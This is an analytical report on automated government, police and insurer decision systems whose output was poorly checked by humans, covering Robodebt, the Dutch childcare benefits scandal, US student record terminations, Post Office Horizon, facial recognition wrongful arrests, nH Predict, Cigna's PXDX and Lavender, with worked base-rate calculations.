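In 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews benefit decisions, began telling the department that an average could not prove a debt. The scheme continued through numerous tribunal decisions rejecting averaging and several inquiries by oversight bodies, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

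The tribunal's first-tier decisions were private and did not bind the department in other cases. After each of these defeats, the department could therefore accept the result for that claimant and keep averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to the second tier, which would have risked a public ruling against the whole method.

In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging alone could not support a debt, and the department left it as a draft. The government did not concede and stop raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court and adverse advice from its own Solicitor-General.

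Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the royal commission. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she writes that she had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the prime minister, Albanese, quotes her report's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

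### Robodebt's scale, settlements and sanctions

The scheme unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. Both totals appear in the Federal Court's 2021 judgment on the class action and in Jones's opinion piece, *Fearful and forceless*. According to the court, the government had collected roughly A$751 million of the debt from about 381,000 people.

The 433,000 figure is the number of people with unlawful debts, not the number of false positives. Some of them had probably been overpaid, though by a different amount. The government never recalculated all the debts from real payslips, so the share of people who owed nothing is unknown. The law didn't require anyone to work it out, because a debt based only on an average was invalid even if the average was right.

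In the first settlement, the government cancelled the debts, refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation. Claimants' lawyers then reopened the case using evidence the royal commission had uncovered about what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the earlier compensation.

Penalties for officials came slowly. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct a total of 97 times. Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate them, saying the royal commission had already fully explored their conduct and new evidence was unlikely, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't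 pursue Robodebt referrals*.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reversed this decision after an independent inquiry and published its findings in March 2026 in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The 445-page report draws on private hearings with 39 witnesses, according to Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, a column that criticises the secrecy. On Line Opinion's *Australia’s anti-corruption commissions have gone too far* reports that the investigators judged only two of the six to have acted corruptly, and that no prosecution followed. This narrower result is consistent with the royal commission's findings, because an official can ignore a legal warning or fail to ask for advice without meeting the legal definition of corruption.

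### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt's calculation was itself wrong. In the Netherlands, a risk score caused part of the harm, but a repayment rule determined how large it was.

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority later settles the final amount. From 2013 the authority used a machine-learning model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model was trained on earlier applications and that its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

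A high score sent the application to a caseworker for manual review. The caseworker knew the system had selected the file but, according to Amnesty, received no information about why the score was high. The caseworker couldn't tell whether the score reflected an unlikely number of childcare hours, which the nursery could confirm or correct, or the applicant's nationality, which was not evidence of an error.

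The reviewer could still check a claim properly without knowing the reason for its risk score, because invoices and bank statements would show whether a parent had used and paid for the childcare. Without that reason, he mainly lacked grounds to doubt the score, and he also could not tell which documents would settle the matter. Parents had the same difficulty, as they were often asked for more evidence without learning what was missing.

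Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. Under the all-or-nothing rule, if a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €15,000 and the benefit covers 80% of it, or €12,000. She can prove that she paid the nursery €14,500 but has lost the receipt for the last €500.

| Rule | Benefit she keeps | Benefit she must repay |
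|---|---|---|
| Benefit in proportion to proven costs | €11,600 | €400 |
| All or nothing | €0 | €12,000 |

The second demand is 30 times the first, and the authority could make such a demand for several years at once. It also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence and refused them the usual payment plan. A family could lose its savings or home over paperwork that an ordinary creditor would have let it correct.

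Dutch courts upheld the rule for years. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held that the legislation left the tax authority no choice, and changed that interpretation only in October 2019. It later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Robodebt claimants could win at a tribunal, but a Dutch parent with a missing receipt could exhaust every appeal and still lose. For most of the period, the number of successful appeals was therefore useless as a measure of injustice.

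### What the model caused and what the rule caused

The authority used the model to help decide whom to examine. Parents with foreign nationality were more likely to face a review, which is a harm even if the review finds nothing. But the model did not set the repayment amount, and it did not select all the victims.

Some of the worst cases began with human suspicion, and removing the software would not have prevented them. In 2014 a team of fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the authority stopped the benefits of hundreds of its customers as a group. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017 and called it disproportionately harsh.

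If the authority had kept the model but made repayment proportional, the mother in the example would still have faced an unfair chance of selection, but her lost receipt would have cost her €400. If it had kept the repayment rule but selected parents at random, nobody would have faced extra checks because of nationality, but any selected parent with a lost receipt would have owed the full €12,000. The rule therefore explains most of the financial ruin, while the model explains part of why it fell on some groups more than others.

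The two may also have reinforced each other. If earlier investigators had recorded a missing receipt as an improper claim, a model trained on their decisions would tend to flag parents who struggle with paperwork. That group overlaps with people who speak little Dutch.

As in Australia, someone inside the organisation saw the problem early. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Managers set the memo aside, and it did not become public for more than three years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, parliament, officials and judges. The government resigned the following month. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

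An early estimate put the number of victims at about 26,000. By mid-2025, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress reports, roughly 69,000 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, so the minimum payments total more than €1.2 billion. Parents with larger losses can claim more. The state also clears many of the recognised parents' debts and pays their children between €2,000 and €10,000 each.

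None of these figures measures the model's error rate, because to qualify, a parent has to show that the authority treated her with bias or excessive harshness, regardless of whether a score, a tip or an investigator's hunch put her on the list.

### 1.3 million students and a police database

In spring 2025 the US government ended the records of thousands of foreign students after searching for their names in a police database. Andre Watson, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, explained the process, which used data matching and spreadsheets, to a judge on 29 April (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025).

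| Stage | Number of people | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Names searched | Just under 1.3 million | Batch search |
| First hits | Over 16,000, then 13,900 | Watson did not explain the first reduction |
| Hits sent to the State Department | Just over 6,400 | Staff compared identities and sorted hits by charge and outcome |
| Valid visas revoked | Over 3,000 | Watson did not know what the State Department's review involved |

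The database, the National Crime Information Center, includes people who were arrested but never convicted, and even missing persons, so being listed in it does not show that someone is a criminal. Watson agreed with the judge that a hit alone would not justify ending a student's record, but told her that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case. Between 10 and 20 federal employees worked on the search, with help from contractors, and he estimated that running the names took two to three weeks.

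The emails in the court file suggest that the later stages were much quicker. At 4:58 pm on 1 April, Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 students for "any action deemed appropriate". The State Department replied at 3:35 pm the next day, separating students with valid visas from those without and asking Homeland Security to terminate the second group's records. A Homeland Security division chief ordered that the records of everyone on the list be terminated fifteen minutes after that reply, which works out at about 1.2 seconds per student.

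Nobody seems to have examined each case properly before those fifteen minutes. One of the 735 was Akshar Patel, whose offence was a speeding incident that he had already disclosed to the government at least twice. His entry listed the case as dismissed. The government's lawyer told the judge that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along.

The State Department sent back all the names it received from Homeland Security. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* says it remains unclear whether the review at either department spared anyone. Another official later estimated that the government had terminated about 5,500 records between January and early May, fewer than the 6,400 referrals. The difference could mean that reviewers cleared some students, but some records may have ended already, and both figures are approximate.

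### A good match for the wrong question

Homeland Security did carefully check whether each student was the same person as the one in the police database, which removed more than half of the first hits. When the government rechecked the identities after the lawsuits began, it found only 23 false matches. If it rechecked all 6,400, the false discovery rate was about 0.4%, which is very good for record linkage.

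The government told the students' universities that the students were failing to maintain their immigration status, rather than that it had found a matching name. Under the regulations, a criminal case counts as such a failure only after a conviction for a violent crime that can carry more than a year in prison. Staff had mostly checked whether they had the right person, then acted as if they had also checked whether that person had broken the terms of their stay.

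*Bushireddy v. Lyons*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in March 2026, concerned a student who had faced a shoplifting charge two years earlier. The spreadsheet entry that led to her termination contained the word "DISMISSED" in capitals, so any reviewer who read it could have cleared her. The judge found the termination arbitrary and capricious, which in US law means that an official decision lacked a rational basis.

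The second student's record was incomplete. Manoj Mashatti had been arrested for drunk driving, and the court had dismissed the charge after he completed probation. The government admitted that it did not know the outcome when it matched his name, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026). To learn the outcome, a reviewer would have had to contact the Texas court or ask Mashatti, but nobody warned him. The judge ruled for him as well. A rule requiring staff to read every entry would have protected the first student but not Mashatti.

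The government argued that terminating a record was only a "red flag" prompting a university or another agency to look into the case. But Homeland Security's website told students with this kind of termination to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. The judge in Patel's case pointed out that officials could have written to the universities asking them to check. The government's lawyer conceded that the reason on Patel's record was "not necessarily the right one", and guessed that staff had picked it because it came with a text box for details of the police record.

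A lawyer for about 125 of the students told the court that none of his clients had received notice. That is hard to defend as normal procedure, because Homeland Security had started only about six terminations in 2024, usually in emergencies such as a threat of violence at a school.

The lawsuits led the government to restore the records within weeks. In May 2025, a California judge blocked it from reversing the restorations or arresting the students while the case continued. In August, the appeals court kept the order's nationwide scope but let the government arrest students on new and unrelated grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*.

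The State Department left its visa revocations in place even after students' records were restored, so a student who leaves the country may be unable to return. Judges can't normally review a single visa revocation, but a Massachusetts judge has allowed universities to challenge the policy of revoking visas in bulk because of database hits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*. The termination also stays in each student's file permanently because officials can't delete the event history, so a future reviewer will have to know what happened in 2025 to read it correctly.

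### Post Office Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Foreign students and Australian claimants had to prove a government record wrong. In England and Wales, people accused of stealing from the Post Office also faced a legal presumption that computers work correctly.

Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu built for post office branches. It didn't score or match people, but its output had a similar effect because the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible for any cash shortfall it showed. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

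Until 2000, a prosecutor who wanted to use computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, partly because it was a nuisance in cases where nobody seriously doubted the machine. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

That evidence was almost impossible for a subpostmaster to get. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the logs of known faults, and prosecutors failed to disclose what they knew, so a defendant could only deny taking the money.

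The presumption also has a base-rate problem, because general evidence that a system is reliable can't settle whether a particular shortfall is real. There were more than 11,000 branches, so a fault that created one false shortfall per thousand branches each year would lead to about 11 accusations a year. If real theft were equally rare, half of the shortfalls would be false, even though the software worked correctly in 99.9% of branches.

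In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 subpostmasters in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by legislation in 2024. In January 2025 the government opened a consultation on the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

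### What inquiries can and cannot establish

The great advantage of an inquiry is its access to documents and witnesses. Holmes's commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Australian government and questioned 115 witnesses. Without that access, the 2014 legal advice and the unfinished draft of 2018 might never have become public, and Robodebt could have been taken for an honest mistake about arithmetic. In Patel's case, the number of names, the number of hits and the fifteen-minute email all came out in a single hour in court.

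The right remedy depends on why an organisation left output unchecked. More recruitment or a slower rollout could have solved HMRC's staffing gap. Robodebt's designers, however, wanted to remove staff because the savings depended on it. Recommending more training to such an organisation would not address the problem, because thorough checks would destroy its business case.

Inquiries are far weaker evidence of how often these failures happen, because governments set them up after scandals, usually large ones. An agency whose caseworkers threw out bad matches in the first month would not have prompted a royal commission. This is the selective labels problem again, applied to whole schemes instead of people. The four schemes therefore can't show what share of automated systems run without vetting, or how often missing checks lead to disaster.

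Court cases similarly leave out many of the people affected. The judge in *Bushireddy* remarked that many students' stories had surely gone untold because only those with the means could sue. Those who sued may also have had stronger cases than the rest, so their success doesn't show that every termination was unlawful.

Inquiries also have the benefit of hindsight. They look for ignored warnings after a scheme has failed, but large organisations produce plenty of warnings about schemes that turn out fine, so an ignored warning can't, by itself, predict which scheme will fail next. Hindsight is a weak excuse for Robodebt, where lawyers and tribunals questioned over five years whether the debts were legal. To estimate how common these failures are, auditors would have to pick schemes at random, including ones that nobody has complained about, and re-examine a sample of their decisions.

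## Individual cases, lawsuits and insider accounts

When a system wrongly flags someone, the case rarely reaches a royal commission. The public hears about it, if at all, from court papers, local reporters and insiders who talk to journalists. These accounts can show exactly which check nobody made, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because they leave out the flags that turned out to be right.

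### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo, North Dakota, and neighbouring West Fargo. A West Fargo investigator searched for the face on one of the cards using Clearview AI, a face recognition service that searches photographs copied from the internet. The search returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

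West Fargo shared the lead with Fargo's detectives at their request. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), then police chief Dave Zibolski said his detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the banks' surveillance photographs. A thief can put anybody's photograph on a fake ID, so even a perfect match to the card would not have shown who had stood at the counter. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, reports a Florida arrest that went wrong in this way, after an offender used photographs copied from an innocent man's Facebook page.

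US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She wrote on a fundraising page that she then spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail and that nobody interviewed her. The face match may not explain all of that time. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that, according to court records, part of it also involved unrelated probation violations. Officers then took her to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges. Her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. She says she had lost her home, car and belongings by then.

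Those bank records would have cleared her in July if a detective had obtained them before asking for a warrant. An even quicker check was available. Lipps has a neck tattoo that the woman in the footage lacked, according to her complaint as described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, a gaming site's summary of Fox News reporting. No witness from the banks had picked her out either, she says in the complaint, which Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* quotes at length. (FRT is facial recognition technology.)

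West Fargo's police had the same lead but did not act on it. They told MPR News that they lacked the evidence to charge anyone for the thefts in their city. Lipps alleges in her suit that an investigator there considered her as a suspect and declined to seek a warrant, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. If that is right, Fargo's police jailed her without the vetting that West Fargo's police gave the same lead.

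Lipps is suing Fargo and its detective Lucas Heck for $10 million. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* describes a filing in which they deny breaking the law and say investigators used face recognition alongside other methods. The city also admits in the filing that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in it. The interim police chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that "our initial investigation could have been more complete" and that the department has since adopted a formal policy.

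### Jalil Richardson, an "85% match" and two witnesses

The evidence against Jalil Richardson was stronger. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park, then learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the surveillance footage through face recognition software, which returned Richardson as an 85% match. The buyer and his brother, who had been at the sale, each picked Richardson out of a photographic line-up.

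Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time sheets showed he was at work when the thief sold the car. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that he spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville. He says the arrest cost him his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

A call to his employer before the arrest would probably have cleared him. His lawyer spent months trying to present the time sheets, according to the Charlotte station WSOC-TV. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026 after receiving them.

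By then, one judge had signed the warrant and a second had found probable cause after a full hearing with Richardson and his lawyer present, the sheriff's office told reporters in Action News Jax's *JSO*. Prosecutors then reviewed the file and charged him. All of them seem to have relied mainly on a face match and on witnesses who thought he looked like the seller. The buyer identified Richardson again at the hearing, but had already seen his photograph in the line-up. As The Volokh Conspiracy points out, a suggestive line-up can alter a witness's memory.

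The case counts against the idea that more human review always helps. Joan Mercer's caseworker can't clear her by rereading the two income figures that produced her flag, nor can a judge clear Richardson by rereading an affidavit that leaves out where he was on the day of the sale.

### What a score of 85 means

The sheriff's office described the 85% as "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", according to Action News Jax. Readers could easily take this to mean that there was an 85% chance Richardson was the man in the car park.

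A similarity score measures how close two lists of numbers are, each computed from a photograph of a face. Robert Dillon, another man whom police arrested after a search by the Jacksonville office, is suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains that some products express the score as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000, and that each manufacturer calculates it differently.

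Turning the score into a probability requires other information, including the size of the gallery. Suppose that 90% of pairs of photographs of the same person score at least 85, that one in a million pairs of photographs of different people also does, and that half the culprits police look for are in the gallery. These rates are invented, but the larger gallery in the table is the size of FACES, a Florida police database, in 2022.

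| Photographs in the gallery | Right candidates per 100 searches | Wrong candidates per 100 searches | Chance that a candidate is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.1 | 99.8% |
| 38,500,000 | 45 | 3,850 | 1.2% |

The same score from the same software can therefore be almost conclusive or almost worthless. The top candidate in the large gallery would do better than the 1.2% average, but an officer couldn't tell from the score how much better.

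Even a probability that two photographs show the same person would not be a probability of guilt. In Lipps's case, for example, the photograph may not show the offender.

Scores can also change how similar faces look to the people comparing them. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 volunteers compared a robber's face with three lookalikes, which researchers had randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale of resemblance, the volunteers gave the face with the 98 an average of 4.2 and the face with the 84 an average of 3.2. They were members of the public rather than trained examiners, and their answers had no legal consequences. But if detectives react the same way, the score will partly influence an officer who looks at the two photographs to "confirm" an 85% match.

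### How a face match contaminates a line-up

In a photographic line-up, a witness looks at the suspect's picture among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. If police found the suspect through, say, fingerprints on a door, an innocent suspect would have no particular reason to look like the culprit, so a witness who picks the suspect out adds real evidence.

Face recognition removes this protection because it picks suspects for their resemblance to the culprit. As the ACLU explains, police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than he does. An honest witness with a good memory may pick the innocent suspect because he is the closest match in the lineup. The identification repeats the software's error but looks like a second piece of evidence.

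A calculation with invented figures gives a rough idea of the effect's size. Suppose a lead has a 10% chance of being right before anyone sees the line-up. Suppose also that witnesses pick the real culprit 70% of the time when he is in the line-up, an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time.

| If the suspect is innocent, he is | Chance of guilt after one witness picks him | Chance of guilt after two witnesses pick him |
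|---|---|---|
| An ordinary suspect | 61% | 96% |
| A lookalike found by software | 13% | 18% |

A detective who assumes the first row when the second applies will think two witnesses have almost proved the case. The calculation treats the witnesses' mistakes as independent, but in Richardson's case the two were brothers who had attended the same sale and may have talked about it, so the second identification could be worth even less.

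The sheriff's office can reasonably point out that both men had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, and witnesses normally identify people more accurately after half an hour than after a glimpse. But both men were wrong, and a longer look doesn't help much if the face in the line-up is similar enough.

Relying on witnesses alone would not be a safe alternative to the software. In *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* (2024), Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues showed 237 people six videos of real crimes and then asked them to find each culprit in a six-person line-up. A freely available face recognition program, using frames from the same videos, was better at telling culprits from innocent people. But it only had to compare six faces per line-up, while police software searches millions.

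The better remedy is evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a time sheet, a bank record or a fingerprint. Under a court settlement, Detroit police may no longer ask for a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. Indiana has a similar law.

### Sixteen known cases

The ACLU keeps the best-known list of people whom US police have wrongly arrested after relying on a false face match. Yu and Wessler added Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth name in spring 2026, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, and Richardson became the fifteenth. In September 2026 Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre on police oversight, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black.

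A witness picked the wrong person out of a line-up in more than half of the 15 cases, according to the ACLU. In many of the cases, police also had, or could easily have got, evidence that pointed away from the suspect.

| Person arrested | Police force and year | Evidence that pointed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprint results that police did not wait for |
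| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | Tattoos covering both arms, unlike the suspect |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida, 2024 | He lived 300 miles from a restaurant where the suspect was said to be a regular |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier |

Dillon's lawyers say that the officer in his case had also searched a number-plate database, and that the results indicated Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the crime. According to the complaint, the officer left this out when he applied for the warrant. If so, the judge who signed it could not have vetted the match, even by reading the application carefully. The case is still open, and these are one side's allegations.

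Kimberlee Williams's case shows how police can receive a face recognition match without being told where it came from. In 2019 and 2020, someone impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national mailing list of police and private investigators, and a person on the list ran it through face recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The bank told the first county's police that the name had come from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. It told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail, although her location-tagged social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma.

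The 16 cases known from the past seven years can't be turned into an error rate. Sixteen is a small number if police run many thousands of searches a year, and supporters of the technology called the early cases isolated mistakes, but nobody publishes the number of searches that led to an arrest, and the 16 are only the cases that became public. Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public almost five years later, and Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. Some later arrests are therefore probably still unknown, and people who pleaded guilty to go home sooner may never appear on the list. One of the ACLU's lawyers has also said that some police deliberately keep their use of the software out of their notes.

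Police reply that face recognition only provides leads. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office calls it "just one tool in a large toolbox" and says it is incorrect to assume that the technology decided Richardson's arrest. Asked about Dillon's case in 2025, the sheriff, T.K. Waters, told Action News Jax that he would probably throw a detective out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause. That rule is sensible, but his office could show that it followed the rule only by naming its other evidence. In Richardson's case, Reason found no other investigative technique besides the line-ups, and the office mentions "other evidence" without saying what it was.

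Written policies had not prevented the arrests either. Jacksonville Beach's policy already called results "strictly investigative leads", according to the ACLU, but did not list what an officer must check before applying for a warrant. In the UK, the police inspectorate found that some officers had treated match scores as entirely accurate and skipped follow-up enquiries, according to Big Brother Watch's summary. The inspectorate also found that forces were not recording how they used the technology, so a British version of the ACLU's list would be even harder to compile.

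### A misread number plate and a suspicious journey

Automatic number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert each plate to text and check it against a list of wanted vehicles. In April 2024, a reader in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 on Brandon Upchurch's plate as a 2, according to news reports on his later lawsuit, and the resulting number belonged to a stolen vehicle. Officers stopped him at gunpoint, and a police dog bit him.

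An officer could have cleared him by reading his plate and comparing it with the alert. This check takes a few seconds, requires no outside records and doesn't depend on the software's reading. Few flags in any field are so easy to vet, but an officer has to check the plate before drawing a gun, since the danger to the driver begins with the stop.

A newer use of the same cameras produces flags that are much harder to check. Software can combine sightings from many cameras to work out where a car has been, and alert police to journeys that look suspicious even if nobody has reported the car. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns* describes an ACLU report on the practice, published on 26 October 2026. Jay Stanley, who wrote the report, says officers who receive such an alert may look for a minor traffic offence to justify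 a stop. One woman on a cross-country road trip says an officer stopped her because a surveillance system had flagged her movements. In some documented cases, officers hid the real reason for the stop.

Stanley predicts that the software will flag far more innocent people than wrongdoers. Bayes' rule supports his prediction if serious criminals are rare among drivers. For example, if one driver in 10,000 is carrying drugs, and the software flags half of these drivers and one in a thousand of the others, about 95% of its flags will be wrong. However, the report describes only incidents and gives no measured rate to compare with this guess.

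An error rate for these flags would be difficult to measure. An officer could compare the wanted list with Upchurch's plate, but an unusual route isn't an offence, so nothing at the roadside would prove the flag wrong. An officer who finds no drugs may conclude that the driver was lucky. If he writes the stop up as a broken tail light, the records won't show the wrong flag and auditors can't count it later.

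### UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the "90% error rate"

A flag from a health insurer's automated system can stop a patient's treatment instead of starting an investigation. Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover older and disabled people. When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home, the insurer decides how long it will pay. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, developed software called nH Predict for such cases. It compares a patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with those of about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient will need.

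In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after less than three weeks of physical therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family then paid about $150,000 over the last year of his life. The families say UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors while knowing that the tool had a 90% error rate.

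News reports and legal commentary have often repeated that number without saying where it came from. The Volokh Conspiracy post, for example, repeats the allegation that the model was "known to have a 90% error rate" and infers that, if that is true, millions of cases could contain errors. It adds that its author knew of no independent research on the tool.

In the complaint, the 90% is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a federal administrative judge later reversed. The families also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Taking both numbers at face value, 100,000 denials would look like this:

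| | Number of denials |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 180 |
| Appealed and upheld | 20 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 |

The 90% covers only the 200 denials that patients appealed. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%, depending on how many of the other denials were wrong. The share would be 90% if wrongly and rightly denied patients were equally likely to appeal, 47% if wrongly denied patients were ten times as likely to appeal, and 15% if they were 50 times as likely. If they were less likely to appeal, it would be higher than 90%.

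The 0.2% figure is also doubtful. It matches one from KFF, a health policy research group, for plans sold on the government's online insurance marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. For Medicare Advantage as a whole, KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and that insurers partly or fully reversed about 82% of the refusals appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about one in ten of all refusals, at least in part. But these data cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and all kinds of treatment, so they don't measure nH Predict's error rate.

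A reversed denial doesn't necessarily mean the software was wrong. The most direct test of the software would compare the number of days it predicts with the time patients actually needed. Staff handle the case between the prediction and the denial, and an appeal may succeed because a doctor sends records that nobody had before. However, the staff may not have been free to disagree with the prediction. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is a margin of about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. An employee with such a target can know that a patient needs another week and still follow the prediction, which makes her review nominal.

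UnitedHealth says that the lawsuit has no merit and that the company doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and care providers plan what a patient will need, and says the company's coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two claims about breach of contract go ahead. The insurance documents told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the families can try to show that software made them instead. The two sides then began exchanging evidence. The families could win this argument without proving the 90% error rate, which remains an allegation.

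### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

At Cigna, another large US insurer, the main evidence is about how long reviewers spent on claims. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on its PXDX system, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it. If they don't match, the system sends the claim to a company doctor to refuse. PXDX follows fixed rules, although lawsuits and headlines have often called it AI.

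Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues approved refusals in batches of 50 without opening the files, which took about ten seconds per batch. "We literally click and submit," he said. One doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month.

Reviews like these can't have removed many wrong refusals, because the doctors saw no evidence beyond the mismatch itself. They could have exposed a wrong refusal by opening the patient's file and looking for a reason for the test that the diagnosis code did not capture. The timing doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, and most could have been right if the list was medically sound.

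Cigna replied that the reporting was biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for common, fairly inexpensive procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because it applies only after a patient has had the treatment. The timing was different with nH Predict, since Lokken's family had to pay while he still needed the nursing home. But a patient refused by PXDX may still get the bill. According to the reporters, Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal, so the company could not have relied on appeals to find the mistakes either.

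### Lavender

The most serious allegations of nominal human review come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news sites, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that at one stage early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

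According to these accounts, the army approved Lavender's list for wide use about two weeks into the war, after staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. If the sample came from the people on the list, the other 10% is a false discovery rate, which would mean about 3,700 wrong names among 37,000. But one officer said the list's size kept changing with the definition of a militant. A lower threshold would normally add names that are more likely to be wrong, so the 10% rate may not hold for later versions of the list.

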